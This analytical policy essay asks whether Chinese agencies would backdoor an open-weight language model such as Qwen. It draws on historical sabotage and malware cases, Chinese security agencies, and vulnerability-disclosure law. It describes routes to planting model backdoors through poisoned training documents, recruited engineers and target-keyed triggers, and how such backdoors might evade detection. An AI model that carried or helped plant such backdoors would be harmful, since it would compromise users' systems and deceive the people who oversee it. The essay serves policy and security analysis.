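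Johansmeyer concludes that Russia's loss was too small to change its calculations. Even a loss three times as large would be 0.047% of Russia's GDP, far below the 0.2% at which insurance scholars start to call an event severe. But a planner would compare the loss with the gain rather than with GDP. By Johansmeyer's figures, Ukraine lost up to $560 million, so Russia lost about 44 cents for every dollar of damage to its target. Even if a large economy can absorb the loss, that is a bad ratio for a weapon.

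Russia also used the damage at home to support its denial of responsibility, pointing to its own infected computers (Fortune, 2018). A planner may therefore count some harm at home as an alibi, which would lower *w*, the weight given to domestic damage. Johansmeyer doubts that Russia gained much from the alibi.

In October 2017, four months after the first attack, another self-spreading program, Bad Rabbit, disrupted Russia's central bank and two Russian media outlets as well as transport in Ukraine. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed it to Russian military intelligence a year later. If Britain is right, the agency doesn't seem to have become more careful after the first attack hit Russian organisations.

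### Weak encryption for export

The United States also tried giving foreigners a weak version and keeping a strong one at home. In the 1990s its export rules limited the encryption that American companies could sell abroad. Netscape, for instance, offered a browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to most foreigners. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the domestic browser was 2<sup>88</sup> times harder to break by trying every key. The policy was public, and its planners expected the strong version to keep Americans safe.

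But American websites wanted foreign visitors, so their servers had to support the weak encryption as well. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, but many servers and browsers kept the old code. In 2015 researchers showed how an attack they named FREAK could use it against people with modern browsers. An attacker between a browser and a website changes the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website replies with a weak 512-bit key, and browsers with a certain bug accept it even though they never asked for it. The attacker can break the key in less than a day, for about $100 in rented computing, and many servers used the same weak key for long periods.

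The Washington Post reported that the vulnerable websites included those of the White House, the FBI and the NSA. The NSA's public website held no secrets, but its vulnerability shows that the government had lost track of where its weakened encryption was.

Two months later, David Adrian and colleagues described a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. Logjam forces a connection down to 512-bit Diffie-Hellman. After about a week of preparation for one widely used prime, the researchers could break individual connections in around a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. No criminals or spies are publicly confirmed to have used either attack, so the harm at home may have been small.

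The separation failed because strong and weak products had to work together. A clean Chinese edition of Qwen would avoid this problem because it would not need to exchange keys with the foreign edition. But the export rules also show that a weakness can long outlast its purpose. Fifteen years after the policy changed, few of the people running those servers would have known why the weak option was there.

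### Separate machines for separate customers

Crypto AG is the most successful known case of a state putting a flaw in a product without exposing its own systems to it. The CIA and West German intelligence bought the company in 1970, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018, according to a 2020 investigation by The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF. The company sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, and even some NATO allies received weakened ones. The American government used other machines to protect its own secrets.

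The main danger to the arrangement came from employees who didn't know about it. One engineer, Peter Frutiger, visited Damascus and fixed the weakness in Syria's machines. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages, and the company fired him in 1977. A Chinese developer that planted a flaw in its model would face a similar problem if its engineers noticed the odd behaviour and trained it away.

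The arrangement still worked for decades, mainly because Crypto AG sold physical machines to customers it knew. Nobody could copy a weakened machine and pass it to an American ministry, as they could with open weights. Crypto AG is a better comparison for the private licences that China's draft export rule could encourage.

### Malware that checks its target

Some states have let malware spread into places they didn't mean to harm and relied on its code to limit the attack to the intended target. Stuxnet, which journalists and researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. It spread through Windows computers but attacked only when it found particular Siemens controllers connected to at least 33 motor drives, made by certain companies and running at the high speeds centrifuges need.

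American industry used Siemens controllers too, so a program less selective than Stuxnet could have done damage at home. The security company Symantec reported that Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. The oil company Chevron later said it had found Stuxnet in its network, where it had done no damage. Stuxnet had spread beyond its creators' control, but its check on the target still worked. However, the infections ended its secrecy by giving researchers around the world copies to study.

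Gauss, which the Russian security company Kaspersky found in 2012, mostly on computers in Lebanon, went further. Its developers encrypted one part of the program with a key that it had to compute from the names of folders on the intended victim's computer. On any other machine the key is wrong and that part stays encrypted. Kaspersky asked the public for help decrypting it, and nobody has announced a solution. If a copy reached the developers' own country, this part could do no harm there, and a rival who captured it couldn't read it. Hackers still use this method. Azerbaijan's Computer Emergency Response Center described a recent attack on government institutions in which the final program could be decrypted only with the serial number of the chosen computer's disk.

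In 2020 the Russian foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates of Orion, a network-management program made by the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then sent the operators an encoded name of the victim's network. The operators used these names to choose which victims to attack further, and the US government later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among those chosen. There is no public evidence of harm to Russian users of Orion. An open-weight model on a closed network could not send such information out, so whoever planted a backdoor in it would have to decide in advance which sessions to target.

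Some criminals use a simpler check. DarkSide, the ransomware behind the 2021 shutdown of America's Colonial Pipeline, checked the computer's language settings and stopped if it found Russian or certain other languages of the former Soviet Union. The usual explanation is that the hackers feared punishment rather than blowback, because Russian police leave hackers alone if they don't attack Russians. The check is imprecise, because a Russian company that runs its computers in English might still be attacked.

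### What home exposure changed

In the table, "changed the design" means that the planners added a limit that protected their own side, though they may have had other reasons for adding it. For example, a target check also makes malware harder to discover, and Stuxnet's developers probably wanted that at least as much as they wanted to protect American factories.

| Case | Exposure at home | Intended limit | Effect of home exposure | Did the limit hold? |
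|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC, including Juniper | Federal agencies and large American companies | A secret key | Probably changed the design | No: an intruder replaced the key at Juniper |
| EternalBlue | Windows across the US government and economy | Secrecy | Neither, until the theft | No: somebody stole the tool |
| NotPetya | Russian companies, especially those with Ukrainian offices | Delivery through Ukrainian software | Neither | No: it spread to Russia |
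| Export-grade encryption | American websites and their visitors | A strong version for Americans | Changed the design | No: attackers could force the weak version |
| Crypto AG | Very little | Different machines for different customers | Changed the design | Yes, for decades |
| Stuxnet | Siemens controllers in American industry | A check for specific equipment | May have changed the design | Yes for damage, no for spread |
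| Gauss | Unknown, probably small | A key computed from the target's own computer | May have changed the design | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| SolarWinds | Unknown | Operators chose each victim | May have changed the design | Apparently |
| DarkSide | Russian computers | A check of language settings | Changed the design, through fear of the police | Mostly |

In these cases, limits based on exact checks or control over each customer worked better than limits based on secrecy. When a limit failed, the planner had usually overlooked a way around it. For example, attackers took over Dual_EC without solving its mathematics, and the NSA may have been right that outsiders wouldn't discover the Windows flaw.

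### Decisions that left no record

Home exposure did not prevent the act in any of these cases, but it may have prevented others. A planner who considers sabotage and drops the idea leaves no malware for researchers to find. Suppose states had seriously considered 100 such acts and home exposure had stopped 80 of them. The public would know about only some of the other 20, all of them cases where home exposure failed as a restraint.

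The bias also affects the last column of the table. A flaw whose limits hold is less likely to come to light, so the public record probably overrepresents cases where the limits failed. Crypto AG's arrangement became widely known only because somebody gave journalists a secret history of it.

The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data, provides a little evidence of restraint. The NSA advised IBM on the design, and critics long suspected a hidden weakness. In 1994, 17 years after the standard was adopted, Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that the designers had strengthened the cipher against an attack that academics discovered only around 1990. But the NSA had also favoured a short 56-bit key, which in the 1970s only an organisation with enormous computing power could hope to break. The agency seems to have protected American users from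 everyone except those with computers like its own, which is the NOBUS principle again.

Most of the cases are also American or Russian. The American ones are better documented because of leaks, investigative reporting and a published charter. Similar decisions in China would be much less likely to become public.

### How model weights differ

A state with a flawed AI model would be worse off than the United States was with EternalBlue, because there would be no patch. Microsoft patched existing copies of Windows before WannaCry spread, which protected many Americans. A Chinese office would have to replace or retrain its own copy of the model.

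On the other hand, the Juniper attack would be harder to repeat. The intruder relied on Juniper to send the altered code to customers as an ordinary release. A rival who changed a public Qwen file after its release would change its hash, and anyone who compared the new hash with the original could notice. The rival would do better to break into the developer before the next release, or to publish a tampered derivative.

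Unlike NotPetya, a model also doesn't spread by itself. A flawed checkpoint reaches only the machines where somebody installs it, so the planner could in theory track the official copies at home, though not all the private ones.

Stuxnet's count of motor drives gave the same result every time, and Gauss's key was either right or wrong. Experiments with partial and similar triggers showed that a language model's response to a trigger is usually less exact. The good record of malware that checks for its target is therefore weak evidence that a trigger keyed to a target would be as safe for the state that planted it.

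EternalBlue also differs because the flaw was Microsoft's mistake and the NSA only kept quiet about it. Dual_EC is the closest match, since someone probably planted the weakness in a public standard that their own government used. Its designers could rely on mathematics that nobody is publicly known to have broken, though even that did not keep a rival out at Juniper. Researchers have not shown that a developer could protect a backdoor in a large language model that well, so a Chinese planner would have less reason than the NSA did to believe in NOBUS.

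## Who in China would weigh the domestic risk

Even serious harm to Chinese banks and ministries might not deter officials from ordering a flaw in Qwen if they would never have to answer for the damage. The weight *w* in the inequality measures how much harm at home matters to those officials. One agency might want the backdoor, while others would have to deal with the consequences and a company would train the model. People who make the restraint argument often treat "Beijing" instead as a single planner with *w* close to 1.

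### The agencies and companies involved

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency, is one of the two bodies most likely to order a backdoor. It spies abroad, hunts foreign spies in China and collects intelligence on people inside the country. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) describes how the MSS exploits software flaws that researchers have had to report to the government, and often hires contractors to do its hacking. The MSS therefore has other ways into many foreign networks. This raises *A*, the gain from its next-best method, and reduces what a backdoor would add.

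The other candidate is the Cyberspace Force of the People's Liberation Army, which the army created in 2024 when it broke up the Strategic Support Force. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the Strategic Support Force could call on civilian data centres and on militias of technical workers from telecom companies, security firms and universities. If the new force kept those ties, its officers may know people at AI companies. The army also uses DeepSeek, so it could suffer from its own sabotage. But the officers who break into foreign networks are not the ones who buy planning software, and they may not consult the buyers before sabotaging a model.

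| Actor | Possible gain | Possible loss | Would it know beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of State Security | Access to foreign networks, and perhaps data on Chinese users | A rival spying in China through the flaw | Yes, if it gave the order |
| Cyberspace Force | Access to foreign networks, or disruption in a war | Flaws in the army's own AI tools | Yes, if it gave the order |
| Cyberspace Administration | Little | Trust in the models it has registered | Unclear |
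| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Little | AI exports and the security of Chinese industry | Unclear |
| State enterprises | None | Break-ins, bad software and penalties | Almost certainly not |
| Developers | Favour with the state | Foreign customers, and flaws in their own products | Depends on how the flaw gets in |

The Cyberspace Administration registers public AI models and co-wrote the October 2025 guidelines. If a registered model were found to have a backdoor, other officials would want to know why the agency had approved it. The industry ministry promotes Chinese technology and oversees how software flaws are handled. Both would have good reasons to object to a planned backdoor if they were consulted.

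State enterprises would bear much of the damage from a sabotaged model but have the least say in the decision. Chinese law makes companies in sectors such as energy, transport and finance responsible for protecting critical systems. A grid company that ran a sabotaged model could suffer a break-in and then be penalized for weak security, without learning that another part of the state was responsible.

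The developers have the most to lose abroad. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Zixuan Li, a director at the Chinese developer Z.ai, as saying that companies need to be open "for people to use our models". But many developers depend on the state. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading ones are making heavy losses while receiving help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. An official who could threaten that support might not need a legal order to get a developer to cooperate with sabotage.

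### What the law can make a company do

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires every organisation and citizen to "support, provide assistance, and cooperate in national intelligence work" and to keep what they learn of it secret. The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to give technical help to the police and security agencies, but it forbids providers of network products from installing malicious programs (CSET translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). Neither law makes clear whether the duty to assist overrides that ban.

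Most of the scholarly argument about these laws concerns Huawei. The company published a legal opinion in which the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun concluded that no law lets the authorities demand a backdoor. The Financial Times' *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* reports that other lawyers and analysts disputed the opinion and pointed out that nobody had tested the law on this question. Hoffman and Kania (2018), in *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, challenged Huawei's assurances, arguing that the laws are ambiguous.

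Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, thinks a Chinese parent company "must do as it's told by Chinese authorities". According to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*, Huawei's lawyers answered that the company could sue the government under the Administrative Procedure Law, and cited a court directory with millions of cases. The number of companies that go to court is weak evidence that one could fight a secret order from an intelligence agency. To bring such a case, the company would have to disclose the order, which Article 7 appears to forbid.

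In 2015, the United States objected to a draft Chinese counter-terrorism law that appeared to require companies to install backdoors and report their encryption keys (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). The version that China passed dropped the explicit demand but still required companies to help with decryption. Legislators may have decided against a general power to order backdoors, or they may have thought the security agencies could manage without one.

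Clarke's view seems more realistic for a large AI company that needs the state's goodwill. But giving the police data about a suspect is a much smaller favour than corrupting a flagship product that the company's own customers use. Alibaba's managers might be unable to refuse, but they could explain the likely damage and ask for someone more senior to approve the plan. In that case, somebody would at least be made aware of the harm within China.

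The law also hurts developers even when nobody invokes it. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), notes that foreign countries responded to Article 7 by scrutinising Chinese companies generally. Alibaba and DeepSeek have to reassure customers about a power that the law gives to the MSS.

### Going around the company's leaders

A security agency that expected objections could try to sabotage a model without involving the developer's leaders. It might recruit an engineer who prepares training data, and Article 7's secrecy duty would give that engineer a reason not to tell the boss. It could also plant documents on websites that the developer is likely to collect, or break into the developer's systems. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor using so few poisoned documents that one person could add them.

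The leaders would have trouble discovering a backdoor afterwards. According to War on the Rocks, no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model is free of backdoors. A chief executive could order extra tests, and they could still miss it. No such case inside a Chinese laboratory has become public, so this is only an inference from what researchers have done elsewhere.

But secrecy would make the backdoor less reliable. A planner who wants the model to write subtly weak code for one foreign company needs far more control than Souly's simple backdoor required. A single engineer cannot easily run millions of test prompts on a large model without colleagues noticing the computing bill. The engineer also can't stop later training from weakening the backdoor or making it respond to other inputs. Someone who plants documents on the web wouldn't know whether the developer had trained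 on them.

An agency that bypasses the developer's leaders avoids their objections but raises the risk that the sabotage will trigger by mistake in China. It also can't ask the developer for a version without the sabotage for domestic use. If the leaders take part, they can help limit the trigger to the intended targets, but they also know which Chinese customers run the model and so have reason to object.

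### The rule that flaws go to the government first

In July 2021 three agencies issued rules on how companies must handle security flaws. The rules took effect that September (Mok, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, 2021). A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must tell the industry ministry within 48 hours. According to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, researchers generally may not publish details of a flaw before the company has had a reasonable chance to fix it, or give those details to foreigners other than the product's maker. Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) confirms that the 48-hour deadline still applies.

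*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces where the reports go after they reach the industry ministry. The ministry must share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT runs a database whose partners include the Beijing office of the MSS bureau that deals with software flaws, and a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem. A report that a company files for defensive reasons can therefore reach people who attack foreign networks.

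The MSS also has its own supply of software flaws. In 2023, 151 security companies supported its separate database. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership requirements that these companies must together employ at least 1,190 researchers and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. These figures are what the rules require, not a count of what the MSS received. Even so, an agency with such a supply has less need to corrupt an AI model that its own country uses.

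The police may benefit too. Leaked chats from the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon mention a request to the police ministry for flaws found at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking competition. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that one researcher who studied the chats called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry.

The reporting rule also benefits Chinese defenders. If security companies can see the reports, they can learn to detect an attack before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have this access, but thought it would give China a significant advantage over the American system. The industry ministry also has a team that helps mobile app makers fix flaws in their apps.

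The figures for industrial control systems look less reassuring. CNCERT published a few hundred flaws a year in these systems between 2018 and 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso thought it was probably waiting for patches before publishing. They also suspected that the ministry wasn't passing reports on to manufacturers. One foreign manufacturer told them it was submitting flaws in its own products but receiving no reports in return. If that is common, Chinese factories are running equipment with flaws that their government knows about but the manufacturers don't.

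The rules cover software, but it is unclear whether a backdoor in a model's weights would count as a flaw in a "network product". Suppose it would, and an Alibaba engineer finds a backdoor that the MSS planted. Alibaba would have to tell the industry ministry within two days, and the report could soon reach the police, CNCERT and the MSS. The MSS would learn early that somebody had found its backdoor, but so would other agencies with reason to complain about it. The engineer would face legal trouble for warning foreign users directly.

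Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, warned The Record that if other governments copied the rule, their collections of unpatched flaws would be a "treasure trove" for adversaries to steal. China's collection carries the same risk. A foreign spy with access to the ministry's reports might learn of the planted backdoor before most Chinese users did.

### The penalty over Log4j

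Within months of the rule taking effect, the industry ministry punished a company for late reporting. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program a huge number of companies use to record what their software does. Alibaba told the American foundation that maintains Log4j, as is normal in the industry. According to Global Times' *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch* (2021), the ministry heard about the flaw from somebody else 15 days later and suspended Alibaba from its information-sharing partnership for six months.

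Global Times, a state newspaper, presented this as defensive. One analyst it quoted said Alibaba should have told the regulators first so that they could protect Chinese networks. The complaint is reasonable, since Chinese companies used Log4j too. But an agency that wanted to exploit the flaw abroad would also have wanted to hear about it before the Americans did, so the penalty is consistent with either motive.

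The legal basis for punishing Alibaba was weaker than the coverage suggested. As South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug* points out, the rule requires companies to report flaws in their own products but only "encourages" them to report flaws in other people's. The ministry punished Alibaba anyway, and Alibaba promised to improve its compliance. This supports Clarke's view that a statute's wording doesn't determine what a large Chinese company will do when officials are unhappy with it.

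### Warnings that the security ministry delayed

The MSS's own database, CNNVD, is supposed to warn Chinese users about software flaws. It provides the closest thing to a measurement of how the ministry weighs attack against defence. Recorded Future's *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, published in November 2017, compares CNNVD with the equivalent American database. CNNVD shared an address, a floor and telephone numbers with an MSS office.

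Flaws appeared in the Chinese database an average of 13 days after their first disclosure, compared with 33 days for the American one. But of 17,940 flaws that both published over two years, 268 appeared in the American database within six days and took more than 28 days to appear in the Chinese one. Recorded Future suspected that the MSS had held some of these back to see whether its hackers could use them.

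The MSS published one flaw, in Microsoft Office, 57 days after it was disclosed. During the delay, a suspected Chinese hacking group was using it against financial analysts who covered telecoms in Russia and Central Asia. Other attackers were exploiting it around the world, including in China. If the MSS delayed the warning on purpose, it left Chinese companies less informed in order to protect an operation abroad.

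The longest delay, 236 days, involved something closer to a planted flaw. Shanghai Adups Technology had made phone software that secretly sent users' text messages, contacts and call records to a server in China. Most of the affected phones were in China. The MSS's entry described only what a "local attacker" could do and left out the transfer of data. Recorded Future could not establish that the MSS had used the backdoor, and the backdoor's link to state surveillance is unproven.

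The Adups case suggests that a security service that watches its own population may count it as a gain when a backdoor that copies people's messages activates at home. The inequality has so far ignored this possibility. The average damage from a false firing, *h*, would then be negative for that service, however much harm it did to the people using the phones. Weak code is different, because it gives the MSS little that it couldn't openly demand from a Chinese company.

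Some of the statistics are weaker than they look. For example, Recorded Future noted that 43% of the 268 flaws were highly severe, compared with about a third of all flaws. But it had selected flaws that the Americans published quickly, and the Americans publish severe flaws fastest, so the sample would contain a larger share of severe flaws even if the MSS had behaved innocently.

A second comparison has a similar problem. The American database was first to publish 31 of the 32 flaws exploited by Chinese hacking groups' malware, and 11 of the 13 flaws linked to the NSA's hackers. With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance. The MSS also published 30 of the 32 within six days, which would have given its hackers little extra time.

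Better evidence came in early 2018, when the researchers looked again and found that somebody had changed the publication dates of 267 of the 268 flaws, by 57 days on average, so that the delays disappeared. Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* adds that 72 of 75 newer cases had changed in the same way, while a sample of ordinary entries had not. Edwards's *Red Vulns Rising* found many dates in the database that appear to be typed by hand and wrong. But careless typing wouldn't explain why nearly all of the suspicious dates changed and the ordinary ones didn't.

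The altered dates could hurt Chinese companies a second time. Suppose hackers had used the Office flaw against a company on 15 May 2017. The MSS did not publish its warning until 7 June, but the altered entry dates it 13 April. As Recorded Future pointed out, an investigator could conclude that the company had ignored a warning for a month, and Chinese law can make companies liable for security failures.

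More recent data haven't settled how the MSS behaves now. Edwards, whose study looks ahead to 2026, found that 84% of the flaws shared by the MSS database and the main American list appear in the MSS database within a week of their publication on the American list. He concluded that China's two databases seem to publish whatever best protects the Chinese public. His data can't establish this, because he also found that both databases slowed their publication of flaws missing from the American list around the time of the 2021 rule. He listed deliberate withholding as one possible reason, though the MSS database has published more of these flaws again in the past year.

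### Official warnings about poisoned models

Chinese officials understand that someone could tamper with an AI model. In August 2025 the Ministry of State Security warned that contaminated training data threatened national security (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*), though it was mostly concerned with false and biased content. In *AI*, a state magazine's commentary on the warning, Lan (2025) described data poisoning as a form of cyberattack in which someone deliberately manipulates a model's training data.

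In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee listed deliberately planted backdoors among the risks in its framework for AI safety. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (April 2026) describes a covert trade in China that puts false data and backdoors into large models, with foreign interference adding to the danger.

The MSS has also warned about foreign models. Anthropic and OpenAI don't officially serve mainland China, so many Chinese developers reach Claude and GPT through unofficial resellers. In June 2026 the MSS warned that these services could leak data across the border, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* adds that the ministry also mentioned possible backdoors for espionage and resellers who secretly swap one model for another. Much of this applies to any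 dishonest reseller, and the warning also suits a government that wants people to use Chinese models.

These statements support the first half of premise 4, that the planners know about the danger. The MSS could hardly claim never to have considered what a backdoored model might do to Chinese users. But the culprit in all of these warnings is a criminal, a careless supplier or a foreigner. An agency that fears other people's backdoors can still trust its own, as the NSA did.

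### One state or one security service

If China acts as a single planner that counts all its losses, it should usually warn its own users quickly and keep a flaw secret only when the gain abroad is large. Much of the evidence fits this. The MSS delayed disclosure of only about 1.5% of the flaws in Recorded Future's comparison, and the industry ministry punished Alibaba for not telling it about a flaw for 15 days. The delays fit too, since such a planner might still keep a few valuable flaws secret.

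The altered dates are harder to explain this way. A government that had weighed the risks and accepted them would have no reason to mislead its own companies about when it had warned them, except to hide the practice from foreigners, which Recorded Future thinks was the aim. Even so, the MSS apparently gave little thought to the legal trouble it might cause Chinese companies, as one would expect of a service that considers only its own losses.

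The MSS would still care about some harm at home. Part of its job is catching foreign spies in China, so it would be failing at that job if a rival used the backdoor against a Chinese ministry. It would therefore give weight to *R*, the loss from a rival finding the trigger, but much less to the harm from faulty code at a provincial tax office.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the leadership. Let *s* be the share of the expected domestic damage that falls on the service itself, and let *c* be the chance that the country's leaders learn of the rest and make the service answer for it in full. Then

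*w* = *s* + *c* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose the backdoor is worth 60 to the service and the expected damage in China is 100. A planner that counted all the damage would leave the model alone. If only 10 of the 100 falls on the service, *s* is 0.1, and the service holds back only if *w* is above 0.6, which requires *c* to be above about 56%.

The leaders would be more likely to weigh the full domestic risk if they had to approve the plan in advance. Xi Jinping chairs the Communist Party commissions for both national security and cyberspace, and either could review such a plan. It is unknown whether either would, and China has published nothing like the American procedure that gives economic departments a vote. Even if the leaders did review the plan, they would depend on the service to estimate how often the trigger might fire by mistake, and the service would have a reason to give a low estimate.

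If nobody asked them beforehand, *c* would depend on what they found out later. They might never connect a break-in at a state bank with code that Qwen wrote two years earlier, since models often write vulnerable code by accident. They would certainly hear about the backdoor if a foreign researcher published its trigger. A service that counts only its own losses would therefore fear public exposure more than untraced damage to Chinese users, and its main restraint would be the chance that somebody outside China finds the backdoor.
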